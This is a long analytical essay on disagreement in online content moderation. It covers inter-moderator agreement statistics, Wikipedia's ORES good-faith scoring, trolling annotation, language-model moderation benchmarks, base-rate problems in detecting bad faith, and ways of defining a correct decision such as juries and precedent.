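Giving two moderators the same comment reveals any disagreement between them, even if neither would have bothered to reverse the other. *Venire* identified only two studies that had done this directly. Lucas, Alm and Bailey (2019), in *Understanding Human and Predictive Moderation of Online Science Discourse*, surveyed moderators of a large science community on Reddit and had them judge comments from it. Koshy and colleagues ran a similar exercise on r/ChangeMyView before their survey of its users.

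| | Science community | r/ChangeMyView |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Lucas and colleagues | Koshy and colleagues |
| Comments that two participants judged | 222 | 134 |
| Comments on which the two disagreed | 23% | 14% |
| Judgments that differed from the original decision | 28% | 26% |

The figures for the science community come from *Venire*'s account of the study. For r/ChangeMyView, Koshy and colleagues give the rate of disagreement between moderators as 14 per cent in their results and 16 per cent in their discussion, while *Venire* gives 13 per cent. The sample was only 134 comments, so the difference is three or four cases. *Venire* also pairs the 28 per cent figure with the r/ChangeMyView sample, but the original paper gives 26 per cent for that sample, so *Venire* probably swapped the two sample sizes. If so, the 28 per cent is based on 1,020 judgments of 798 comments.

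Four of r/ChangeMyView's 19 moderators took part. They saw each comment with the comment it replied to and the post that started the discussion, and marked which rule, if any, the comment broke. The researchers chose the comments to cover many routes through the moderation process. Twenty had been neither reported nor removed. Most of the others came in small batches for each rule, such as comments that moderators had removed without a report, or that users had reported under one rule and moderators had removed under another.

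Such a sample contains many more doubtful comments than an ordinary day's posts, so the 14 per cent can't be taken as the rate for everything people write on r/ChangeMyView. Koshy and colleagues call the result preliminary.

Participants differed from the original decision nearly twice as often as they differed from one another. If all moderators worked under the same conditions, the two rates should be about equal, because the original decision is one more moderator's opinion. But the original moderator worked in a live queue, where she could read the whole thread and look up the author's history, and she may have been in a hurry. The researchers also included removals that no user had asked for, and some of those decisions may have been unusual. The 26 per cent therefore reflects these differences as well as disagreement about the rules.

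An average also doesn't show how disagreement is spread across comments. A rate of 23 per cent could mean that the team splits evenly on 46 per cent of comments and is unanimous on the rest, in which case it has a set of hard cases it could learn to recognise. It could equally mean that about 13 per cent of the team would dissent on every comment, because a few members are stricter or more lenient than the rest. Two opinions per comment are too few to distinguish between these possibilities.

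The measured rate of disagreement also depends on what moderators are asked. Koshy and colleagues cite an early study of Slashdot, a technology news site that asked moderators to review each other's decisions, in which 92 per cent of the reviews judged the decision "fair". But a moderator can think a decision is fair even if she would have made the opposite one. To find out whether a case allows for reasonable disagreement, platforms need to ask moderators for an independent verdict before showing them a colleague's decision.

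On comments that both groups judged, pairs of ordinary r/ChangeMyView members took directly opposite views 28 per cent of the time, twice the moderators' rate. In the paper's counts for the rest of the survey, pairs of users split on 43 per cent of comments reported for failing to challenge the original poster's view, 37 per cent of those reported for rudeness, 28 per cent of those reported for accusations of bad faith, and 15 per cent of those reported for misuse of the community's reward points.

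The rule that divided users most did not concern anyone's motives. Users gave these answers before seeing the rules, and many probably saw no harm in a comment that merely agreed with the poster. The figure for accusations of bad faith concerns whether members may make such accusations. Whether an accusation is true is a harder question, and nobody in either study had to judge it.

### Agreement by chance

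The science moderators agreed on 77 per cent of the comments. This sounds high, but two people who decided by tossing coins would agree half the time. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the share of cases on which the moderators agreed, and C is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

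Kappa has several versions, which differ in how they calculate C, the rate of agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa is for two people who judge all the same cases, and it uses each person's own removal rate. If one moderator removes 60 of 100 comments and the other removes 40, by chance they will both remove a comment 24 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.4) and both keep it another 24 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.6), so C is 0.48. Fleiss' kappa pools all the verdicts, and it also works when different people judge different cases or when more than two people judge each one. In this example, half of the pooled verdicts are removals, so C is 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.50.

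*Venire* gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 for the science moderators, from which one can work backwards to the agreement expected by chance:

C = (0.77 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.31 / 0.54 ≈ 0.57

Chance alone would thus have produced about 57 per cent agreement. With two possible verdicts, roughly 69 per cent of the judgments must have gone one way and 31 per cent the other, since 0.69² + 0.31² is about 0.57. The moderators disagreed on 23 per cent of the comments, a little over half the 43 per cent expected by chance.

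Whether 0.46 is good enough depends on its use. Stack Overflow (2018) had employees, moderators and registered users rate whether comments on its question-and-answer site for programmers were unwelcoming. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance in a similar way, and noted that social scientists look for values close to 0.8 or more. Agreement was low by that standard, and lowest among moderators and registered users. Employees called more comments unwelcoming than the other groups did but agreed with one another more, so a stricter group isn't necessarily less consistent.

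Kappa can mislead when one verdict is rare. Suppose two moderators agree on 86 per cent of comments, roughly the rate on r/ChangeMyView. If each removes half of the comments, kappa is 0.72. If each removes only one comment in ten, they would agree on 82 per cent by chance, and kappa falls to 0.22 even though they disagree just as often. A platform that reports kappa should therefore also report the rate of disagreement and the share of comments removed.

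### Why moderators disagree

Two volunteers on the nutrition board could reach opposite decisions about the man in the salt thread for several reasons. One may have pressed the wrong button, or skimmed the thread after an hour in the queue. Or she may have seen only the sixth reply, while her colleague also read the post in which the man says he can't tell who took part in the trial. Both may have read everything, but one thinks "participate in good faith" forbids only deception and the other thinks it also forbids wearing people out. Or they may read the rule the same way, but one cares about the woman's peace and the other about a patient who may need an answer.

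Slips, such as pressing the wrong button, are the easiest cause of disagreement to fix. Shorter shifts or an easy way to undo a decision might help, but clearer guidelines won't, because the moderator already knows the rule. A team can estimate how often slips happen by giving moderators some of their own old cases without showing them their earlier decisions. Koshy and colleagues included five such comments for each moderator in their exercise. The share of changed decisions is only an upper limit on slips, because some moderators may have changed their minds.

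Missing context is hard to notice. In Alipour and colleagues' logs, human moderators disagreed about a comment that began "Glad to see we're on our way back up!" and went on to mention buying during quiet moments at work. The final decision was to remove it. Nothing in the text explains why, so the moderators may have known something about the author or the thread. Guidelines can help by telling moderators what to read before deciding, and software can help by showing it to them.

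In the r/ChangeMyView exercise, moderators asked for more information in only a few cases, but moderators don't always know what they are missing. If the man in the salt thread has asked four other members the same question, a moderator who hasn't heard of those threads has no reason to ask about them. The exercise also concerned rules about visible conduct, which moderators can often judge from one comment and its parent.

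Training and clearer guidelines should help most when moderators disagree because they read a rule differently. According to *Venire*, moderation teams usually develop shared guidelines over time, often after an incident in which they felt a user had crossed a line. Many also give new moderators little preparation. In one interview study it cites, a moderator recalled the team's instruction to "do whatever you feel makes the [community] better". Two people given that instruction will apply "no trolling" differently, and the team could reduce the difference by discussing a few dozen old cases with them.

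Showing people the rules is not enough to make them agree with moderators about individual comments. After giving their own opinions, the r/ChangeMyView users saw the community's rules and said which ones each comment broke. They then found fault with many more comments, at a rate closer to the moderators' removal rate, but were hardly better at picking out the comments that moderators had removed.

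The moderators, who had experience applying those rules, disagreed half as often as the users did on the same comments. Their experience may explain the difference, but the team may also have recruited people who already thought alike, and the two groups saw the comments in different layouts.

Moderators who know a rule and read it the same way can still disagree because they have different values. r/ChangeMyView lets members award a "delta" to someone who has changed their view, and its rules forbid joke or sarcastic awards. In the exercise, one moderator preferred to let users award deltas for whatever reason they liked, and another saw little point in removing comments that broke the rule. Both seem to have understood the rule. They didn't think breaking it mattered much, so a clearer version would not have changed their minds.

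A precise rule can still settle what a team does if the members accept it. One r/ChangeMyView moderator told the researchers that the team banned accusations of bad faith because so many users did not consider them inherently rude. A volunteer who thinks an accusation was justified can still enforce that ban, whereas a standard such as "no bad faith" leaves room for her own priorities. *Venire* also notes that some communities have split over policy disputes, which restores agreement within each new team.

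Professional moderators work under their employers' policies, which should leave less room for such differences. *Navigating the gray areas of content moderation* (Stockinger, Schäfer and Lecheler, 2025) draws on interviews with 18 professional moderators about which uncivil comments they thought warranted action, and examines how their views varied between organisations, platforms and individuals. Alipour and colleagues cite the interviews to support the view that ambiguous content, the application of rules and subjective factors can all lead to legitimate disagreement among moderators. Eighteen interviews cannot establish how often professional moderators disagree, but they give reason to doubt that pay and a company policy eliminate disagreement.

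The logs and the two exercises don't show how much of the disagreement comes from each cause. A team could find out by asking two moderators to review again the cases they disagreed on, first without any new information, then with the whole thread and the author's relevant history. If they still disagreed, they could discuss what the rule means and then judge a new set of similar cases. Any remaining disagreement would mostly reflect differences in what the moderators value, and the team could remove it only by adopting a more precise rule or choosing moderators who think alike.

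## How well do AI systems judge intent and disputed cases?

Wikipedia began using a system called ORES to score edits for good faith around 2015, several years before platforms began moderating with large language models. Halfaker and Geiger (2020) explain the need for it in *ORES*. People were editing the English Wikipedia about 142,000 times a day, and every edit went live without review. At ten edits a minute, volunteers would have needed 483 hours to check a day's edits in all languages. If a model picked out the most suspicious tenth, they would need about 48 hours.

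### Good faith as a score

When the developers asked the volunteers who patrol for vandalism what the software should look for, the volunteers described two kinds of damaging edit. Some seemed meant only to cause harm. Others, which Wikipedians call "good-faith" edits, looked like the mistakes of someone trying to help, often a newcomer who needed a careful explanation. The developers therefore had volunteers label damage and good faith separately, and trained a model on each.

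Identifying a vandal who fills an article with gibberish is easier than answering the question in the salt thread, because a sealioner hides his purpose and the vandal doesn't.

To reduce bias against certain groups, the developers had volunteers label the edits in an interface that showed the change to the article but not who had made it. The model, however, used information about the editor. *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (Tran, Hill and colleagues, 2019) describes the model's 24 features for the English Wikipedia. Many concern the text, such as swear words, words missing from the dictionary, repeated characters, and references added or removed. Others record whether the editor left a summary of the change, was an administrator, or was using a newly created account. Newcomers' edits are damaging more often, so the model could improve its predictions by counting newness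 against them, even though a new account doesn't make an edit any worse.

For each edit, ORES returned a label and a probability, such as "not damaging, 0.90". Volunteer programmers decided how to use these scores, and some built bots that undid any edit above a chosen score. In 2016 staff at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia's servers, began work on filters that would let editors combine the scores for damage and good faith. An editor who wanted to help beginners could then look for edits that were probably damaging but well meant.

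Halfak's entry in Wikimedia's public issue tracker, *Lack of intersection between damaging & goodfaith for English Wikipedia*, reported that the filter team couldn't find any edits that scored above the cut-offs for both damage and good faith. The team had set the damage cut-off so that at least 60 per cent of the edits above it would be damaging, and the good-faith cut-off so that at least 99.5 per cent of the edits above it would be in good faith. Halfak asked whether the models had failed or the team had chosen the wrong cut-offs. Strict cut-offs may explain the result, but if the two scores nearly always moved in opposite directions, the good-faith model was mostly detecting damage, as the other model already did.

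Halfaker and Geiger give accuracy figures only for the damage model. Of 19,445 labelled edits, 743 were damaging. The model caught 55.5 per cent of those, and only 34 per cent of the edits it flagged were damaging. Its AUC was 0.923, which means that a randomly chosen damaging edit had a 92 per cent chance of scoring as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one.

With a lower cut-off, patrollers could skip 88 per cent of all edits and still see 75 per cent of the damaging ones, though nearly four in five of the edits they checked would be harmless. That is worthwhile when a person reads each edit before undoing it, but a bot using the same cut-off on the English Wikipedia would wrongly undo more than 13,000 edits a day.

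Tran and colleagues compared ORES with the judgment of four people, who marked more than 3,000 edits as damaging or not without seeing who had made them. Against these labels, ORES's AUC was only 0.66 to 0.81, depending on the group of editors, and was lowest for established registered users. In some of the disagreements, the human coders had noticed things that ORES couldn't detect, such as links to spam websites. This comparison doesn't show how well ORES recognised good faith.

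The Wikimedia Foundation has since replaced ORES with Lift Wing, which still runs some of the old models without retraining or updating them. A newer model, described in Wikimedia's *Machine learning models/Proposed/Language-agnostic revert risk*, estimates the chance that an edit needs to be reverted (undone). Its developers aimed to make it more accurate and fairer than ORES. But its score doesn't distinguish a vandal from a clumsy beginner, so a patroller who wants to treat them differently has to judge which one made the edit.

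### Labelling trolls

Researchers have studied trolling much less than hate speech or cyberbullying. Diaz-Garcia and Carvalho (2025), in *A survey of textual cyber abuse detection using cutting-edge language models*, noted that earlier reviews had largely overlooked it. In one of the more careful attempts to label trolling, Luis Gerardo Mojica of the University of Texas at Dallas collected excerpts of 1,000 Reddit conversations from August 2015.

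In *Modeling Trolling in Social Media Conversations*, Mojica (2016) had annotators record four things about each excerpt: what the writer of a comment suspected of trolling intended, whether the writer hid that intention, what each person who replied took it to be, and how that person responded. Labelling the writer's intention separately from how others read it allows for people who mistake a sincere comment for trolling or fall for a troll's pretence. For the version in *A Trolling Hierarchy in Social Media and A Conditional Random Field* (Mojica, 2017), paid crowd workers did the labelling after a qualifying test that only 5 per cent of applicants passed.

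| | 2016 version | 2017 version |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Two, who had trained together on 200 conversations | Three crowd workers for each excerpt |
| Unclear excerpts | Annotators could discard them | Mojica settled those without a majority |
| Kappa for the writer's intention | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Kappa for whether he hid it | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Kappa for the responder's reading of it | 0.80 | 0.73 |

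The two versions use different kinds of kappa, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. The trained pair also had an easier task, because they could drop excerpts they were unsure about, which a moderator can't do with reports. The crowd workers agreed more about what the responder believed than about what the writer intended, probably because responders often say they think someone is trolling, while trolls seldom state their intent.

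Sealioning would fall under hidden intentions. In the 2016 version, annotators judged that 11.5 per cent of the suspected comments hid a malicious or playful purpose and that 34.7 per cent displayed one openly. Mojica's first classifier didn't correctly identify any of the hidden cases. The best model in the 2017 paper did far better, but it also used the replies to the suspected comment, which showed how other people had reacted.

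Those reactions are unreliable evidence. In the 2017 data, 14.4 per cent of the replies were false accusations, denouncing comments that the annotators considered innocent. A model that learns from replies may therefore give accusers too much influence over the verdict. Singal complained that people who accuse others of being a "sealion" are often the ones acting in bad faith.

Mojica found the conversations by searching for replies that contained "troll" or a close variant. Only 44.3 per cent of the comments he collected this way involved trolling. The search would also have missed trolls who were convincing enough that nobody used the word in reply.

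For *@GROKSET* (2026), Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues collected more than a million posts from X in which users had brought Grok, the platform's chatbot, into public conversations. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether each conversation contained trolling and, if so, what kind. One kind was sealioning, which they defined as "Disingenuous repeated questioning to exhaust participants."

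Their instructions to Gemini make the distinction that a moderator of the salt thread would need. Persistent questions are not trolling if the person is "genuinely seeking to understand or challenge a point", and are trolling only if they are disingenuous, repetitive and meant solely to exhaust the other side. But under the decision rules later in the same prompt, Gemini must answer yes if the conversation contains sarcasm or clear misinformation. The rules therefore count a sincere person who is sarcastic or misinformed as a troll, which contradicts the definition.

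The researchers seem to have foreseen a related problem in a different analysis, where their prompt warned Gemini that its training might predate the events of 2025 and that it shouldn't assume reports of them were false. The trolling prompts lack this warning, so Gemini could have mistaken true news for misinformation and the person who posted it for a troll. Many of the questions were also addressed to Grok, and it is unclear what it would mean to exhaust a chatbot.

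Three people reviewed the 366 Grok replies that other software had flagged as toxic, but the paper reports no such check of the trolling labels. The researchers justify using Gemini by citing earlier studies in which language models agreed closely with human annotators on complex social judgments, though they acknowledge that automated labels may be biased. Success on other tasks is only weak evidence that Gemini can recognise a disingenuous question, so the labels mainly show which conversations Gemini calls sealioning.

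### Six models and 24,000 decisions

Alipour and colleagues tested language models on moderators' decisions, using the Reddit logs in which they had counted disputes. They took 1,000 cases from each of 24 communities. Half were disputed, and the disputed and undisputed cases were each split evenly between final approvals and removals. The models received the comment and the community's name, description and rules, and had to approve or remove the comment. The researchers again counted the last decision in the log as correct.

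They scored the models by macro-F1, which prevents a model from doing well by always giving the more common verdict. It starts from two measures for each verdict. For removals, precision is the share of the model's removals that moderators also removed, and recall is the share of the moderators' removals that the model caught. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

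Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for removals and the F1 for approvals. Suppose moderators removed 50 of 100 comments and approved the rest. A model removes 70, including 41 that the moderators removed, and approves 30, including 21 that they approved. Its decisions match the moderators' on 62 comments. Its F1 is 0.68 for removals and 0.53 for approvals, so its macro-F1 is about 0.60. Tossing a coin would score about 0.50, and removing everything would score 0.33.

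The models included two sizes each of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

| Model | Undisputed, people only | Undisputed, bot involved | Disputed, people only | Disputed, bot involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
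| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

Llama 70B scored highest on undisputed human decisions, at only 0.61. On disputes among people, it scored 0.51 and Qwen 32B scored 0.52, both about chance. The other four models scored below chance, which can happen when a model gives one verdict far too often.

The drop from 0.61 to 0.51 is a little hard to interpret. The researchers balanced approvals and removals across all disputed cases, but they don't give the balance among disputes that involved only people. If 80 per cent of those ended in removal, flipping a coin would score 0.45, and 0.51 would be slightly better than chance.

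Disagreement also can't fully explain the low scores, because the models did just as badly on undisputed decisions that involved a bot. Bots often act on information that isn't in the comment, such as the age of the account. A model that sees only the comment and the rules can't predict those decisions, even if they were easy to make.

Some human decisions would have been just as hard to predict. Almost 40 per cent of the comments in the logs were there because moderators had put a whole thread under review. If the test sample included such comments, an inoffensive one could count as a removal merely because of its thread. This may partly explain why the models did so poorly even on undisputed human decisions.

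### Would a better model do better?

Alipour and colleagues concluded that improvements in models may not be enough. They relied partly on a measure of difficulty called pointwise V-information, or PVI, which shows how much a comment's text helps a model predict what happened to the comment:

PVI = log2(probability with the text) − log2(probability without the text)

Each probability is the one the model gives to the decision moderators reached. Without the text, a model can use only how common each decision is, which gives a probability of 0.5 in this sample. If reading the comment raises that to 0.8, PVI is about 0.68. If reading it lowers the probability to 0.2, PVI is about −1.32, because the text was misleading. Moderators disagreed about the comment that began "Glad to see we're on our way back up!" and finally removed it. Its PVI was −2.41, which means that after reading the comment,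 the model gave removal a probability of only about 9 per cent.

Disputes among people had lower PVI than undisputed human decisions across almost the whole range, from the hardest comments to the easiest. Disputes involving a bot had higher PVI, as one would expect if many were plain mistakes by word filters. The researchers wrote that such measures "prove the intrinsic difficulty" of the cases moderators had to deliberate over.

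PVI can't prove that, because it measures difficulty for a particular family of models. A letter in Hungarian, for example, is hard to understand only for someone who doesn't read Hungarian. The researchers calculated PVI with RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model far smaller than most of those they tested, and gave it only the text of each comment, without the community's rules. Their results show that RoBERTa-large had difficulty predicting the outcome of these disputes from single comments.

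The scores of the six models don't settle the question either. Within each family, the larger model did better on disputes among people. Llama rose from 0.39 to 0.51 and Qwen from 0.46 to 0.52, while their scores on undisputed human decisions barely changed. Both rises ended near the level of a coin toss, so the larger models may only have been less inclined to give everyone the same verdict, and still larger models might not improve further. The test also can't show how the much stronger models available by late 2026 would do.

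Even a far stronger model would struggle with the same prompt, because in a case like the salt thread the evidence is in the earlier posts. A more capable model may make better use of those posts, for instance by noticing that the man never engages with anything the woman writes, but it still needs to see them. The researchers are probably right that capability alone won't be enough, but their experiment doesn't show what a capable model could do with the whole thread.

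Some of the difficulty would remain even then. When two moderators have read everything and disagree about what matters, a model can't tell from the thread which of them will act last. Communities also differ. The researchers estimated that Llama 70B's chance of matching a moderator's action in a disputed case was about 46 per cent in a community somewhat below average and 60 per cent in one equally far above it. A model that has read a team's past decisions might do better than one that has read only its rules.

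A fairer test would give a current model and a moderator new to the case the same thread, rules and account history, then compare how often each agreed with the rest of the team. It should also report trolling separately. Alipour and colleagues base their claim that trolling is a "blind spot" for language models on a broad category of borderline comments that also includes advertisements and low-effort posts. Comments in that category were not clearly easier or harder for Llama 70B.

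### When bad faith is rare

Alipour and colleagues' sample contained equal numbers of removals and approvals, which makes models easier to compare but is very unlike the usual mix on a forum. Suppose 2 per cent of a forum's 10,000 members act in bad faith, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them (its sensitivity) and clears 95 per cent of everyone else (its specificity).

| | Detector accuses | Detector clears | Total |
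|---|---|---|---|
| Acting in bad faith | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Sincere | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 accusations are correct, or about 27 per cent. If the developers had tested the same detector on equal numbers of sincere and insincere members, about 95 per cent of its accusations would have been correct. A forum that saw only the second figure would greatly overestimate how often the detector's accusations would be correct.

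Catching every member who acts in bad faith would raise the share of correct accusations only to 29 per cent. For half of its accusations to be correct, the detector would have to clear about 98.2 per cent of sincere members, and for nine in ten to be correct, it would have to clear 99.8 per cent. The same problem occurred with ORES. Its damage model cleared about 96 per cent of harmless edits, but damaging edits were so rare that roughly two in three of its flags were wrong.

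A forum can improve these odds by using the detector only on reported members. If 20 per cent of them act in bad faith, about 82 per cent of the detector's accusations will be correct. This assumes the detector is as accurate on reported members as on everyone else, which is doubtful, because the sincere people who get reported tend to be those who look insincere. Members also report people they dislike.

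Checking every thread raises the chance that a sincere member will be wrongly flagged for bad faith at least once. If the detector wrongly flags a sincere member in 5 per cent of threads, and its errors are independent, a sincere member who takes part in 20 threads has a 64 per cent chance of being flagged at least once. In practice the errors won't be independent. Someone whose ordinary way of writing triggers the detector may be flagged repeatedly, while others are never flagged.

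### Who gets accused

Soon after ORES went into service, editors complained that it was biased against people who edited without an account. The developers tested this by rescoring the same edits after changing only the information about who had made them. When they attributed the edits to anonymous or new editors, an early version of the model marked nearly all of them as damaging. A different type of model could still distinguish good edits from bad ones, but the editor's status still affected its scores. In one example, the estimated chance that an edit was damaging rose from 6.1 to 8.8 per cent when the developers marked the editor as unregistered.

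Newness is some evidence that an edit is damaging. In Tran and colleagues' hand-labelled sample, about 35 per cent of edits by people using an account for the first time were damaging, compared with about 7 per cent of those by established users. But a penalty for newness falls equally on careful and careless first edits, and newcomers can do nothing to avoid it. They could be at a further disadvantage in judgments of bad faith, because they also lack the history that might show they are sincere.

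A classifier can also mistake a comment for trolling because of its subject. Mojica found that his 2016 classifier too readily labelled comments as trolling when they contained words such as "black", "feminism" and "racism". Trolls often use these words, but so do people who discuss racism because they have experienced it. The classifier also missed the remark "your comments fit well in Stormfront", because it had no information that Stormfront is a white supremacist website.

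Errors can also differ between languages. Volunteers on the Italian Wikipedia found that ORES treated "ha", Italian for "has", as a laugh and therefore as a sign of vandalism. A current language model is unlikely to make that mistake, but the broader problem seems to persist. In 2026, Meta employees complained that the company's AI systems often missed nuance outside English.

An AI moderator's instructions can let viewpoint affect its judgments. The GrokSet rules treat clear misinformation as a sign of trolling, so Gemini's position on a disputed fact affects whom it labels a troll. On the nutrition board, such a system could label a member a troll for repeatedly questioning the standard advice on salt, but not a member who defends the advice just as stubbornly.

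A platform could look for such biases with the method ORES's developers used. It would change only one feature of a thread, such as the questioner's dialect or the side of the argument he doubts, and compare how often the AI moderator accuses him. The changes need care, since rewriting a post in another dialect can also alter its tone. The platform should then report false accusations separately for each group. Suppose that one member in ten writes English as a second language, and that the detector wrongly accuses 10 per cent of sincere members in that group and 5 per cent of the others. The overall rate of false accusations would rise only from 5 to 5.5 per cent, which few people would notice. But if bad faith is no more common in that group than elsewhere, about 84 per cent of the accusations against its members would be false.

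## What counts as a correct decision when moderators disagree?

Saying that a detector falsely accused someone requires first deciding which accusations were false. Suppose three of the nutrition board's volunteers would keep the sixth reply in the salt thread and two would remove it. An AI moderator that removes it agrees with two competent people and disagrees with three, so whether it made a mistake depends on how a correct decision is defined.

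The volunteers may disagree both about whether the man wanted an answer and about how much persistence the board should tolerate, even from sincere people. The first is a matter of fact that no vote can change, but the second is for the board to settle. There are at least five ways to define a correct decision, and most treat these two questions alike.

| The correct decision is the one that... | Assumption | Problem with bad faith |
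|---|---|---|
| a moderator took last | Whoever acted last knew best | She may only have been the most senior or the most stubborn |
| most moderators would take | Individual errors cancel out, and numbers can settle differences in values | Moderators who read the same thread all lack the same evidence |
| a chosen jury would take | Some people's judgment should count for more | Jurors know how a post strikes them, but not why someone wrote it |
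| matches past decisions | Similar cases deserve similar treatment | A sincere thread and a sealioner's can look identical |
| comes from a fair procedure | People can agree on a procedure when they can't agree on the outcome | A fair hearing can still end in a false finding |

### The last word and the majority

Alipour and colleagues scored language models against the last action in each Reddit case because that decision stayed in force. This is a sensible target for predicting what will happen to a comment, but it is an odd definition of correctness. If one moderator restores a comment on Monday and another removes it on Tuesday, the correct answer changes, although nobody has learned anything new about the person who wrote it.

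Experience might justify giving the last moderator's view more weight. In disputed cases, Llama 70B's decisions matched those of experienced moderators slightly more often than those of newer ones. The researchers estimated that a large difference in experience (two standard deviations) raised the chance of a match from about 53 to 56 per cent. But a model and an experienced moderator can make the same mistake, and the researchers wrote that one could read contested cases as "a site of power exertion".

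Developers of classifiers more often have several people label each example and keep the most common label, so a three-to-two vote and a five-to-nothing vote are both recorded simply as "toxic". *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on how much this can overstate a classifier's performance. One toxicity model had an AUC of 0.95, which looks nearly perfect, but only 0.73 once the test properly accounted for the people the majority had outvoted.

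A majority can also outvote the people who know most. Gordon and colleagues give the example of a transphobic comment, which LGBTQ people may understand better than the general population. On the nutrition board, most volunteers may never have faced a sealioner. They may also share a dislike of people who question the standard advice on salt, in which case a unanimous vote would be little better evidence of the man's motives than one volunteer's opinion.

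### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues propose choosing openly whose judgment should count. Their method, jury learning, starts with 107,620 social media comments. Five people rated each comment for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4, and the 17,280 raters also reported their gender, race, politics and other characteristics.

The researchers first train a model to predict how each of these people would rate a comment that none of them has seen, much as a film service predicts what each subscriber will enjoy. The model combines information about the text, the individual rater and the groups she belongs to, so it can learn both what members of a group have in common and how she differs from them.

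The system's operator then describes who should fill each seat on a jury, usually of twelve. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. The median of these averages is the verdict, and a comment counts as toxic if it is at least 1. The system also reports how many of the juries would have decided the other way.

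It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. Suppose a similar system rated bad faith on the nutrition board. Members who come for support would give the sixth reply 1.2 on average, and those who come to discuss research would give it 0.7. A jury with six of each averages 0.95 and keeps the reply. If two seats move from the research group to the support group, the average rises to 1.03 and the jury removes the reply.

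When Gordon and colleagues tested the model on new comments, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier, which gives one answer for everybody. A version that used people's groups but not their individual habits was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals. Someone who fills the seats by race or gender therefore knows fairly little about how those jurors will vote. The model also did better at predicting the average rating of ten people who had judged the same comment, with an error of 0.27 against 0.41.

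The researchers then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original data. Their verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's on 13.6 per cent of comments. Pairs of raters had disagreed about these comments 46 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the rest. But the comparison changed the model as well as the jury, so some verdicts may have changed for reasons unrelated to the moderators' choices. The new verdicts also weren't necessarily better.

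In the salt example, whoever allocates the seats decides the case. Gordon and colleagues accept much of this objection. They write that a jury of racists would produce a racist model, and they defend the process without promising that its outcomes will be fair. They reply that an ordinary classifier also reflects particular people, those who happened to label the data, and that choosing a jury openly at least lets others argue about the choice. They want organisations to publish the make-up of their juries and let anyone try out alternatives. They also warn that a platform could use a jury to avoid taking a position and then escape blame for the results.

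Jury learning works well for toxicity, where much of the question is whose reaction should count. It works less well for bad faith. A woman who has dealt with sealioners may recognise tactics that others miss, but she can't tell from the sixth reply whether the man was able to open the link. A real juror could ask him, or change her mind after hearing from the others, whereas jury learning only predicts how she would have rated the text on her own.

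### Following precedent

Courts often interpret a vague law by looking at how earlier courts applied it. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) adapts this idea to moderation by either people or language models. Software finds the 15 past cases whose text is most similar to the new one. The decision-maker marks each as a precedent or not applicable, and the most common outcome among the precedents becomes the decision. A tie goes to the outcome of the most similar case.

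Suppose a volunteer on the nutrition board receives 15 old threads of persistent questioning and marks seven as precedents. If four of the seven ended in removal, she has to remove the sixth reply, even if she herself reads the thread in the man's favour.

Chen and Zhang compared this method with applying written rules. For three Reddit communities, they counted a decision as accurate if it matched what the moderators had actually done. Community members were 23.3 percentage points more accurate with precedents than with rules on r/Coronavirus, and 16 points more accurate on r/Games. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo gained 23.9 and 32.9 points. Neither the members nor the model improved significantly on r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their personal conflicts. Chen and Zhang suspect that precedents had less to clarify there because the moderators tolerated so many ambiguous comments.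 The human tests used only ten comments from r/Coronavirus and twenty from r/Games. Precedents also did better in two further tests, on groups that rate toxicity differently.

The precedents had to be binding to produce these gains. Participants also gave their own decisions after reading the old cases, and in four of the five groups these were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on the rules. This is not very surprising, because accuracy on Reddit was measured against past decisions by the same teams. The experiment shows that precedents help people predict what a team will do. If the nutrition board has been too hard on persistent questioners for years, an AI moderator that follows its precedents will be just as hard on them and still score well.

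Chen and Zhang's method also relies partly on the definitions it might replace. Each precedent is an action that a moderator took, and when precedents conflict, the method follows the majority. Chen and Zhang acknowledge that a court would deliberate further in such cases.

The search for similar cases is a larger problem for bad faith, because it compares wording, and a sealioner's wording resembles a sincere person's. An old thread with much the same six requests may have ended in a ban because the moderators knew that its author had boasted elsewhere about wasting people's time. A judge's written opinion would mention the boast, so a lawyer could argue that the new case is different, but Chen and Zhang's system shows only the old comment and its outcome. The system still leaves a useful record, because two volunteers who disagree can compare the old cases they relied on.

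### A fair procedure

People who disagree about the right outcome might still agree on how to reach a decision. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, take this approach from international human rights law, which mainly binds states but influences how companies regulate speech. They read it as requiring whoever restricts speech to be impartial, follow rules, and explain the decision so that people can challenge it. By this standard, a judge who decides by coin toss wrongs the defendant even if the verdict is right.

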